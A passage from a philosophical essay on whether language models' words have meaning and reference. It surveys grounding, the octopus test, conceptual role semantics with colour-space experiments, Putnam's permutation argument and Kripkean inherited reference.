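Later evidence has gone against this prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their retelling of the story, A and B might never detect the octopus. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise, which is evidence that they are not just looking up old replies, as they could in principle. In 2026 models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so there were no written answers for them to copy.

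Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that developers train these models with human ratings, images and automatic checks as well as text, so the models' success doesn't show what can be learned from form alone. That is a fair point, but it doesn't support Bender and Koller's original account of what would go wrong with the catapult and the bear. The octopus also has a disadvantage unrelated to form, because it has read only one correspondence between two people, who may never have mentioned bears, whereas a language model has read a great deal about them.

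Suppose the octopus advises A to lash the sticks into a spear, stand tall and shout, and when A does this, the bear goes away. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because it hadn't learned what the words meant, so its success removes their evidence that it hadn't. But it doesn't prove that the octopus meant anything, because it may have intended only to keep the conversation going and found a string of signals that did so.

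Bender drew the more radical conclusion in 2021, with Timnit Gebru and two other co-authors, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. ("Stochastic" means governed by probabilities.) The paper is mostly about other matters, such as the energy that training uses and the prejudices in text from the web, but it also argues that a language model stitches together bits of language according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. People automatically interpret what they read by imagining what the writer had in mind, even when there was no writer. On this view, a better model creates a more convincing illusion of meaning.

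The parrot comparison illustrates well how fluent speech could be empty. It doesn't show that a model's speech is empty, because the dispute is over whether the model has any states that are about bears or sticks. It also gives no reason to expect bad answers, so someone who accepts it could consistently expect models to keep improving at everything.

### Five senses of "grounding"

People who think that a model's words are empty often say that the words lack grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière found writers using this term in at least five senses. For the word "coconut":

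- **Referential grounding** connects the word, or an inner state, with actual coconuts.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it with inner representations of sights, sounds and movements, such as how a coconut looks and what it is like to throw one.
- **Relational grounding** connects it with other words, such as "fruit", "husk" and "palm".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that speakers do to make sure they have understood each other, as when B asks whether A means the green coconuts or the brown ones.
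- **Epistemic grounding** connects it with a store of information, such as a database entry on coconuts.

A language model trained on text clearly has relational grounding, and one that searches a database also has epistemic grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding bears on whether a model's words or inner states are about anything. The other four kinds of grounding connect representations with other representations, or presuppose that something already has content.

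A database entry on coconuts, for example, consists of more words, and one can ask what makes those words about coconuts. Relational grounding faces a similar difficulty. There could be any number of coherent networks of words, and something has to explain why a particular network fits our world. (Conceptual role theorists would reply that a word can have a meaning without this kind of connection to the world.)

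The case against sensorimotor grounding is more surprising, because such grounding was Harnad's own solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representation of "coconut" would be richly connected to its representations of colours, sounds and movements. But like a language model, the network would receive only records of people's interactions with the world and would never interact with a coconut itself. If its states are about coconuts, something other than the connections between those states must explain why.

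A defender of Harnad could answer that a coconut in front of a camera causes the picture of it, whereas it doesn't cause the word "coconut" to appear in a book. But this answer relies on the causal connection rather than the sensory format. Words in books are causally connected to coconuts too, by longer chains that include the people who wrote them. In their 2026 restatement of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people rely on such chains for much of what they know, including everything most of us know about quarks.

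The argument also applies to Bender and Koller. Coelho Mollo and Millière classify the relation between expressions and intents as a form of communicative grounding. If A's message about the bear has its meaning because of what A intends, her intention must already be about the bear, and the definition doesn't explain how. This is no objection to the definition if it aims only to say what it is for words to have meaning, but it does mean that the definition can't show by itself that a language model has no states with content. We would still need to know whether the model has intentions, or anything else that could play the same role.

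Agreeing that reference is what matters doesn't settle whether language models' words refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models have referential grounding because of what their training selects for. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière haven't solved the problem.

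### Titus on statistics and meaning

If a model's words mean nothing, something else has to explain why they are so often the right words. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus (2024) proposes the Statistical Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people use words systematically, so which words occur near each other correlates closely with what the words mean. A system that tracks only how words occur together will therefore produce text that looks as if the system tracked their meanings.

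Titus judges it by what she calls the Functioning Criterion. If a system understands language, the contents of its states must figure in the causal explanation of what it does. Carrying information about meaning isn't enough. A tree's growth rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information. Titus allows that purely formal processes may ultimately drive everything the system does, so she doesn't require content to be an extra force. She asks whether an account that appeals to content explains the system's behaviour better than a purely formal one.

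Her main example starts from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Subjects read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They tended to judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia gave the problem to three systems, all simpler than today's language models, that represent each word as a vector. He averaged the vectors of the words in Linda's description, and in all three systems the result was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". He suggested that people might reason with something like these vectors.

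Titus has a simpler explanation. Descriptions like Linda's appear near the word "feminist" more often than near "bank teller", so a system that registers only where words occur would give the same answer without any sensitivity to what it is to be a feminist. She extends this explanation to GPT-3's ability to summarise. An article often contains phrases such as "I will argue that", repeats its key terms and has its main points in the first sentences of paragraphs, so a system could pick out much of what matters without grasping any of it.

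One could object that being sensitive to these patterns is the same thing as being sensitive to meaning. Titus replies that when people judge Linda to be a typical feminist, they take her to have a certain property, and they can also recognise feminists and bank tellers when they meet them. If understanding were only sensitivity to patterns among words, we would be wrong about our own understanding too.

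The explanation is convincing for Linda, where the relevant statistics are easy to name. It is harder to assess for a model that solves a new problem, where nobody can say which statistics about words would yield the answer. If "statistics" covers any regularity a network could extract from text, however abstract, the hypothesis fits every possible performance. It also no longer competes with an explanation in terms of content, because a network might be sensitive to what words mean *by* exploiting such regularities. Titus could restrict the hypothesis to simpler patterns, but it would then have to explain much more than it did when she wrote.

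### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

Titus treats the Statistical Hypothesis as the default because developers optimise these models to predict text. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a cruder version of this thought, the inference that a model trained to predict the next word does nothing else. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but it doesn't follow that reproducing is all a mathematician does. Similarly, to predict the last line of a proof, a model may well have to do something that amounts to working out the proof.

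Titus doesn't commit the fallacy in its crude form. She calls it an interesting possibility that training for prediction could produce sensitivity to meaning, and describes how to look for it. Researchers would propose an account of the steps by which a network reaches its answers, find internal states that might correspond to those steps, and alter those states to see whether the output changes as the account predicts. She knew of one relevant result, for an older model called BERT, but found it unconvincing because researchers had fine-tuned the model on examples labelled for the structure they later found. She adds that such a study should also rule out word statistics as the explanation.

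She doubts that fine-tuning with human ratings made the difference in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, trained by a similar method, scored about twice as high as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. But nearly all of the improvement came from answers such as "I have no comment" where the older model would have said something false. That is a good reason not to read much into the score, though it has little bearing on later models, which solve problems that GPT-3 could not.

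Learning to predict text sometimes gives a model more than a record of which words occur together. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to choose "are" over "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Language models generally get this right. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, it got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been using that information. They also cite models that were trained only on sentences in which the verb comes right after its subject, yet still chose the right verb when many words separated the two. These models had learned something about sentence structure that they couldn't have got from counting neighbouring words. But whether a subject is plural is a fact about the sentence, so these results don't show that any state of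 the model is about keys.

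## Colour words and meaning as conceptual role

Even if no state of a language model is about keys, the word "keys" might still mean something when the model produces it. That depends on whether a word must be linked to things to have meaning. According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning lies mainly in the part it plays in thinking.

Ned Block set out a well-known version of the view that meaning is conceptual role in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). In one of his examples, physics students learn "force", "mass" and "acceleration" together, partly by learning that f = ma, which doesn't define any of the three in words they already knew. Piantadosi and Hill point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that most of us can't say what forces or masses ultimately are, but our thoughts about f = ma aren't meaningless.

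Block's conceptual roles run from sensory stimulation, through reasoning and decisions, to bodily movements. Part of the role of "red" is that looking at a tomato prompts the thought "that's red", and another part is that a driver who thinks "the light is red" brakes. Block called these roles "short-armed" because they stop at the skin, whereas the "long-armed" roles that Gilbert Harman preferred extend to the tomato and the traffic light themselves. Block treated the short-armed role as one of two factors in meaning, and the other was the relation between thoughts and things in the world.

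In a model trained only on text, "red" has an even shorter arm than Block's, because it connects only with other words.

### Justice, postage stamps and the King of San Francisco

Replying to the octopus test, Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful even though there is nothing to point at. We can think about a "perpetual motion machine" even though one couldn't exist. We can even reason that if there were a King of San Francisco, he would live in the Presidio.

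"Justice" is a better example than "King of San Francisco" because it is harder to explain for someone who thinks reference is basic. They can explain "King of San Francisco" fairly easily, since it is built from words that do refer, such as "San Francisco".

Piantadosi and Hill's best example is "postage stamp", because stamps are real, familiar objects. They imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody learned the word by considering these cases, but we can recognise all of them as stamps. Roughly, something counts as a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, the meaning of "stamp" changed too, and nobody had to be told that you could buy stamps with a card.

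If a model assigns high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered, then on this view it has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill expect text to be good evidence for conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Whether a particular model has learned these roles is an empirical question about how its internal states relate to one another, and they think nobody can answer it from the training data alone.

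They don't claim that models have full human concepts. They think reference can be one part of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others, and they accept that the octopus lacks the part of the concept "coconut" that involves what coconuts look like. They also think meaning comes in degrees. People meant something by "water" before anyone knew it was H₂O, and chemistry later enriched the concept.

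### Recovering the colours from text

Colour is a good test case for this because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. They use a space called CIELAB, which gives each colour coordinates for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. The further apart two colours are in the space, the more different they look.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the CIELAB colour space with representations of colour words in three models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). They took the 18 most common names from a study in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips, and placed each name at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name. To represent the names in each model, they put each one into 366 simple sentences, for instance to describe an object as red,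 and averaged the vectors the model computed.

Their first test ranked all the pairs of colour words by similarity, once according to the model and once according to CIELAB. It then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. BERT reached 0.24 at its best layer and ELECTRA 0.23. A τ of 0.24 means roughly that, given two pairs of colours, the model's ranking matches human perception of which pair is more alike about 62 percent of the time. The match is weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it wasn't luck. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of "violet" included purple, lavender, pink and orange.

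In their second test, the researchers fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to CIELAB and used it to predict the positions of chips left out of the fitting. The score was the share of variation the map explained, minus the share it explained after they randomly reassigned the colours. ELECTRA scored as high as 0.78. This is probably weaker evidence than the first result, though it looks much better, because the chips left out mostly had the same names as chips used in the fitting. A map could therefore do well just by learning where each of the 18 names belongs. Simple counts of which words occur next to each colour word scored 0.72.

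*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) reports a harder test of GPT-3, a larger text-only model. The prompt listed 63 colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue light to mix. Apart from the six primary and secondary colours, all the examples came from one region, such as the reds. The model then had to use the codes to name colours from other regions, such as navy blue. Its first answer was right 23 percent of the time, against 10 percent for the largest version of GPT-2. The scoring was lenient ("red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red"), but there were 367 colours to choose from, and many of the wrong answers were close, such as "wine" for dark red.

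GPT-3 might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, so each name went with a new code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. GPT-3 still scored 21 percent. When they assigned the names to codes at random, its score fell to 11 percent. They found the same pattern with compass directions. After seeing examples of north and east, GPT-3 named south and west correctly 30 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent when the compass was rotated and 8 percent when the names were scrambled.

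These models are old and their scores are modest. But comparing rotated with scrambled colours is the right test for a conceptual role theorist, because the two differ only in how well they preserve the relations among the colours.

### Smelling flowers and listing what comes to mind

The word "flower" is connected with smells and textures that people seldom describe. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared the ratings that four models and thousands of people gave to about 4,400 words. Seven of the scales measured qualities with no direct connection to the senses, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smell, and five covered actions with a particular part of the body, such as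 the torso.

For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than the people agreed with each other. The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, matched the human level of agreement in 6 of 14 comparisons on the non-sensory scales and in none of the 22 on the sensory and bodily scales. GPT-4, whose training included images, matched it on all seven non-sensory scales, four of the sensory ones and two of the bodily ones. It improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales closely related to vision. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so images may not explain all of the improvement, but it would be odd for a general improvement to favour the visual scales.

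A sceptic could say that this is what you would expect from a system that has never smelled anything. But the same article cites studies in which people born with little or no sight handled colour concepts much as sighted people do. These people have other senses, but nobody infers that they mean nothing by "red", and a defender of conceptual roles can say that a text-only model has a thinner concept of a flower rather than none.

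A result from May 2026 is more awkward for Piantadosi and Hill, because it concerns abstract words, which should be their easiest cases. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, a task that people had done in an earlier study. They sorted the answers into kinds, such as feelings, social situations and verbal associations, and checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same words. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They also resembled one another more than people, and the larger models weren't reliably better.

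When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate how strongly a noun relates to emotion, colour, morality and so on, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 among people. So the models have much of the information but don't produce it unprompted. The first associations that come to mind are only a small part of a concept's role. But if a concept's role is its meaning, a system that connects "justice" with other words, where people connect it with anger or a courtroom, means something slightly different by it.

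### Rotating the colour circle

Suppose a model had every relation among the colours exactly right. Its words might still name the wrong colours. Take six colours spaced evenly around a circle, and reinterpret each word so that it names the colour 120 degrees further round:

| Word | Position | Usual colour | Colour after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0° | red | green |
| "yellow" | 60° | yellow | cyan |
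| "green" | 120° | green | blue |
| "cyan" | 180° | cyan | magenta |
| "blue" | 240° | blue | red |
| "magenta" | 300° | magenta | yellow |

Suppose each colour word is reinterpreted to name the colour 120 degrees further around the colour wheel, so that "red" means green. "Yellow lies between red and green" then means that cyan lies between green and blue, and "red is opposite cyan" means that green is opposite magenta. Both sentences are still true. The distances between colours also stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the colours' angles, and adding 120 degrees to both angles doesn't change that difference. So if these relations alone give the words their meaning, nothing makes "red" mean red rather than green.

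Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds are a real-life version of this. GPT-3 did almost as well with the rotated codes as with the true ones, which is good evidence that it had learned how the colours are related. The result also shows that those relations fit more than one set of colours.

The natural reply is that colours have other connections. Yellow is lighter than blue, so rotating the real colours would disturb some relations. People also write that blood is red, which would be false if "red" named green.

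One can save the rotation by reinterpreting "blood" as well, so that it names something green, and then reinterpreting whatever people say about blood. Hilary Putnam showed in 1981 that this always works. Take any one-to-one rearrangement π of all the things in the world. If a name used to refer to a thing x, let it now refer to π(x). If a predicate such as "is red" used to be true of certain things, let it now be true of exactly the things that π puts in their places. Then:

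Suppose "a" originally refers to x, and a new reading uses a permutation π of the objects to make "a" refer to π(x) and "F" apply to the things π assigns to the original F-things. On the new reading, "a is F" is true if and only if π(x) is one of the rearranged F-things. This holds if and only if x is one of the original F-things, which is the condition for "a is F" to be true on the old reading.

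The same reasoning extends to relations, so every true sentence stays true however many sentences there are, and neither more text nor a better model helps.

Putnam's reinterpretations are bizarre, though. "Blood" might name lettuce, and "is red" might be true of things with nothing in common. Some philosophers, following David Lewis, think that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit what people say. If so, a rich enough web of relations might nearly settle what "red" refers to. But naturalness would then help determine reference, and it isn't part of the conceptual role. Goldstein and Levinstein, who regard the colour studies as good evidence that models mirror the structure of the world, also accept that structure alone doesn't settle what a state refers to.

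Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a word can have meaning without a definite reference. That is fair for "wit" but much less attractive for "ripe tomatoes are red", because if "red" could equally well refer to any of six colours, it isn't settled what would make the sentence true. Block saw a related difficulty. Millière and Buckner report that he wondered whether a conceptual role is itself content or only helps to determine content.

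### Two anchors

Tying just two of the six words to their colours can fix the reference of all six. The words can be assigned to the colours in 12 ways that keep all the distances: six rotations (counting the one that changes nothing) and six mirror images. Tying "red" to red leaves two, the correct assignment and a mirror image that swaps yellow with magenta and green with blue. Tying "green" to green as well leaves only the correct one.

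This makes the experiments with text look more impressive. A model that has learned the relations would need only a few links to the world to fix what the rest of its words mean. Merullo (2022) reported something similar in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. A single trained linear map was enough to pass images from a vision model to a text-only language model whose weights stayed fixed, so the two models must have organised their material in similar ways.

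But the anchors have to be of the right kind. Patel and Pavlick's examples tied "red" to the code (255, 0, 0), which is more text. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, the version of the theory that puts most weight on inference, needs some interaction with the world. Someone who can use "this is a cat" has to be able to move from seeing a cat to the sentence, and from the sentence to acting towards the cat. With colours, that would mean calling tomatoes "red" on sight and handing over the red wire when asked. An externalist about reference would instead look for the anchor in how human speakers have used the word.

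### What "and" means

Logical words seem to be the best case for meaning as conceptual role, because "and" doesn't name anything. Its meaning plausibly consists in two rules: you may infer "A and B" from A and B as two premises, and you may infer either one alone from "A and B". A model that reliably follows both rules would then mean *and* by "and".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this account of "and" for the sake of argument but deny that it helps language models. The rules only describe a pattern, which many things fit. An electronic AND-gate, for example, outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The 1s and 0s could stand for true and false, bright and dim, or high and low voltage. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B can be true or false, and in their view a model's sentences can't be.

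If 0 stands for true and 1 for false, the same gate computes *or*, since its output is then true whenever at least one input is true. So even for logical words, a pattern of symbols fits two readings, as it did for colours.

This is a convincing argument that "and" can't be the first word in a language to get its meaning, but it is less convincing against Piantadosi and Hill, who think all the words get their meanings together. They would say that A and B have content because of *their* roles. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this, but their reason comes from the rest of their case, where they argue that speakers' intentions are necessary. We can also tell the two readings of the gate apart once the symbols affect what a system does, because a system that acts on the sentences marked 1 and ignores those marked 0 is treating 1 as true.

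### Holism

If the meaning of a word is its whole role, any difference in role is a difference in meaning. Suppose Ana thinks every stamp has a picture on it, while Ben knows that some are only barcodes. Their concepts of a stamp have different roles, so they mean different things by "stamp", and when Ben tells Ana she is wrong, he isn't contradicting her. Because "stamp" is connected with "letter", and "letter" with nearly everything else, the difference spreads through their whole vocabularies. On this view, a language model would never mean quite what its users mean, and each round of fine-tuning would change the meaning of all its words.

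One reply is that only some connections count towards meaning, such as the one between stamps and paying for delivery. But W. V. Quine attacked this idea in the 1950s, and philosophers still have not agreed on a principled way to separate these connections from ordinary beliefs about stamps.

The other solution is to require only similar meanings, not identical ones, which fits Piantadosi and Hill's idea that meaning comes in degrees. The colour studies measure this similarity. However, Abdou and colleagues had to match the model's "red" with people's "red" before they could compare the two, and a strict holist could ask what justifies that match. Piantadosi and Hill mention a 2017 result that helps here. Researchers used the overall shape of each language's vocabulary to align word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the system in advance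 which words corresponded.

### Association and inference

"Salt" and "pepper" often occur together, but neither implies the other, whereas "scarlet" implies "red" even if the two words never appear side by side. Conceptual roles are supposed to consist of implications like this, but training a model to predict text rewards it for learning both kinds of link. Millière and Buckner think the most serious problem for the view is that the correlations a model learns might only simulate inference, without the normative force that makes it a mistake, and not just improbable, to say that a scarf is scarlet but not red.

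Some evidence suggests that models treat the two kinds of link differently. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words which occur mainly in set phrases tended to match the human colour space less well. In "red tape", for instance, the word "tape" tells you nothing about the colour. If the match came only from recording strong associations, we would expect such words to match at least as well as others.

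That doesn't supply the normative force. But it isn't obvious where people's inferences get theirs either, since people also reason badly and are disposed to keep doing so. If it comes from other people correcting us, developers correct models too. If it comes from our grasping the rules and trying to follow them, we need an account of grasping a rule, and a conceptual role theorist will want to explain that in terms of roles. Every theory of meaning has to explain this normative force, so the objection counts against models only together with an explanation that excludes them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick, a co-author of both colour studies, argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the matter by examining models' representations, and not by thought experiment alone.

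### Thinking without senses

David Chalmers argues more generally in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses. It might do mathematics or reflect that it exists. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it can't think or understand.

A pure thinker may not be possible. Human beings learn arithmetic by counting things they can see and touch, and describing a mathematician with no senses doesn't prove that one could exist. But anyone who says that *all* thought needs senses has to explain why the thought that 7 is prime would need them. Chalmers's conclusion doesn't imply that any actual model thinks, and it is compatible with some concepts depending on the senses. Colour concepts are the obvious candidates. A pure thinker might know that red is more like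 orange than like green without knowing what red looks like.

The question is different for the many current models that aren't confined to text. Such a model can answer "red" when given a photograph of a tomato. The word's role then begins with something like sensory input, as Block required, and on the rotated interpretation the model would get the colour of every ripe tomato wrong. Tools provide something like action, since a model can use them to write code that turns a heading on a web page red, look at a screenshot, and fix the code if the heading came out orange. Millière and Buckner say that language models have neither sensory inputs nor behavioural outputs in any straightforward sense, which is true of text-only systems but much less clearly true of models that can process images and use tools.

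However, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that image input isn't sufficient for reference, connecting a language model to cameras and tools isn't enough to give its colour words their full meaning. In Block's two-factor theory, short-armed conceptual roles stop at a system's inputs, and the second factor covers how its words relate to the world beyond them.

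## The name "Peano" and reference inherited from human speakers

A word might also be connected to the world through the people who used it earlier. Suppose Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The article and the text are both wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. But Luke's text can only be wrong if it is about Peano. If "Peano" in his text meant "whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete", it would refer to Gödel and the text would be true.

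Now suppose the friend is at a picnic, where some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells the same sentence. The friend could treat the trail as a message, but the ants haven't said anything about Peano, true or false. Mandelkern and Linzen, who adapted this pair of cases from older ones, ask whether a language model that outputs the sentence is more like Luke or more like the ants.

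### Ignorance and error

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of the view that a name refers through a description the speaker associates with it. The name refers to whatever the description is true of, provided it is true of only one thing. John Searle later replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions, most of which have to fit. If this view were right, a language model would need to know which facts about Peano pick him out in order to refer to him.

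Saul Kripke argued against this view in lectures in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. His argument from ignorance is that many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator or that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. Those descriptions fit other people too, but these speakers still refer to Cicero and Feynman when they use the names. His argument from error is that some people believe only one thing about Einstein, that he invented the atomic bomb. He didn't, but they are still talking about Einstein, which is why we can correct them. Luke's case is another argument from error.

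Luke could use a safer description, such as "the man his contemporaries called Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this could also be false. Perhaps everyone who knew Peano called him Georg Kreisel, and the name "Peano" came later. The description "whoever the people I got the name from were referring to" would still pick out Peano in that case, and some philosophers still defend theories of this kind. But it picks out the right man only because it relies on other people's use of the name.

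On Kripke's account, someone first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. Other people learn the name from those who already use it, and pass it on. Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano, whatever Luke believes, because it goes back through the article and a long series of earlier speakers to Peano himself.

Hilary Putnam made similar points about words for kinds of thing. Most English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, and may believe the same things about both. But if such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam thought this was possible because ordinary speakers rely on experts who can tell the trees apart. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people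 on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

### From Luke to a language model

According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a model's training text consists of forms that people had already used to refer to things, so it is a mistake to think of it as bare form. If Luke can inherit the reference of "Peano" from one false sentence, a model trained on the same sentence may be able to inherit it too. The model can't detect the word's history from the text, but neither can Luke, who is wrong about that history.

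Inherited reference would also solve the problem of the rotated colour circle without giving the model a camera. The relations among colour words may fit several assignments of words to colours, but the people who wrote the text used "red" for red things. Similarly, if engineers on Earth and Twin Earth trained two models on identical text, the models could have identical weights and still differ in what their word "water" referred to.

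To make the idea more plausible, Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He becomes a competent user and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Most people would probably say that Izzy is referring to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who plainly wants something, and that may be why we readily count him as a speaker.

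Luke belongs to a community of speakers who pass the name along, and Mandelkern and Linzen admit they have no decisive argument that a model does too. They think models seem closer to Luke than to the ants, because models use language in apparently ordinary ways. If membership also requires drawing some normal inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", that shouldn't be especially hard for a system that specialises in connections between words.

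The argument is also limited to names and words for natural kinds. Baggio and Murphy, who reject externalism, point out that the argument does not cover words such as "democracy" or "love". Nobody fixed the reference of "love" by pointing at a sample. A conceptual role theory accounts better for words like these, so the two approaches may complement each other.

### An aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke added a condition that poses a problem for language models. When someone learns a name, they must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If Kripke hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his new use of the name is causally connected to the emperor, but he is now talking about the aardvark.

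One response is that the required intention is very modest. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that it is at most an implicit intention to use the word as one's community does, which small children presumably have without ever thinking about reference. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke's "Peano" would then refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could have even the implicit intention.

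In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to explain reference without Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and he separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so he thinks later use requires only that the speaker *doesn't* intend to change the reference, a condition that a system with no intentions meets trivially. When someone first learns a name, though, something has to ensure that they will keep using it as others do. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that design does it in language models, because engineers build them to use words as the training text does. Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like deciding to name a pet aardvark "Napoleon", and a model isn't free to make that sort of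 decision.

A chatbot can depart from the usage in its training text. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the chatbot will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark for the rest of the conversation. But this supports Koch's view more than it undermines it, because the chatbot is following the user's practice rather than starting its own.

Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls this strategy needlessly controversial. He objects that models don't use words the way people do, because they process them as vectors and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, gives two answers that both seem right. He says that he was describing what engineers build models to do, not how models do it, and that Kripke's whole point was that speakers needn't be able to recognise what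 they refer to.

Green's alternative is simpler. He could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs, as long as he produced the words with sensitivity to their grammar. On this view, models' words have their usual meanings because models are sensitive to grammar. Koch replies that one must also intend to be speaking the language, citing someone whose cough sounds exactly like "go". The cough is a poor counterexample because grammar plays no part in producing it, so Green's condition already excludes it. But Green still has to explain why sensitivity to grammar should be enough to connect "mbwa" with dogs.

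Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, attributes the missing intention to the people who built the model. He denies that training connects a model to Kripke's chains. In his view, the training text is only data about which words follow which, just as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. But he thinks ChatGPT's answers can still be true or false, because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. He compares these answers to automated messages from a bank. Wheeler and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account. When the bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, although no employee has either of them in mind.

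The comparison with counting is unfair to Koch, because the number of "and"s in a book hardly depends on its subject, whereas a model produces "Peano" where it does largely because people wrote about Peano. The designers' intentions also can't determine what the name refers to on their own. Nobody at OpenAI was thinking of most of the names that ChatGPT uses, and an intention that its answers be true picks out Peano only if "Peano" already refers to him in its users' language. Wheeler also says that ChatGPT treats names rather like detailed descriptions. If so, a model trained mostly on false claims about Peano might refer to someone else, which is the kind of result Kripke wanted to avoid.

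A bolder reply to Kripke is that his condition was a mistake. In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Pepp argues, according to Millière and Buckner's summary, that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a name's reference. She appeals to cases in which people refer involuntarily, and to young children's competence with language. The children matter more here because a small child who repeats "Grandma" may never have had the right intention. Someone who blurts out a former partner's name refers to that person without meaning to, but could still have had that intention when they first learned the name.

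If repeating a name is enough to refer, parrots and tape recorders might seem to refer too. Pepp could accept that the words they produce refer, since a recording of Luke saying "Peano" presumably contains a name of Peano. This would be harder to accept if borrowing a name were supposed to show something important about the borrower.

### Madagascar and the main source of information

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) is the earliest book-length case for applying externalism to AI. Cappelen and Dever think philosophers designed the standard theories around human beings, and that we should remove the features that only happen to be true of humans before applying the theories to machines. For names, they draw on Gareth Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information someone associates with it.

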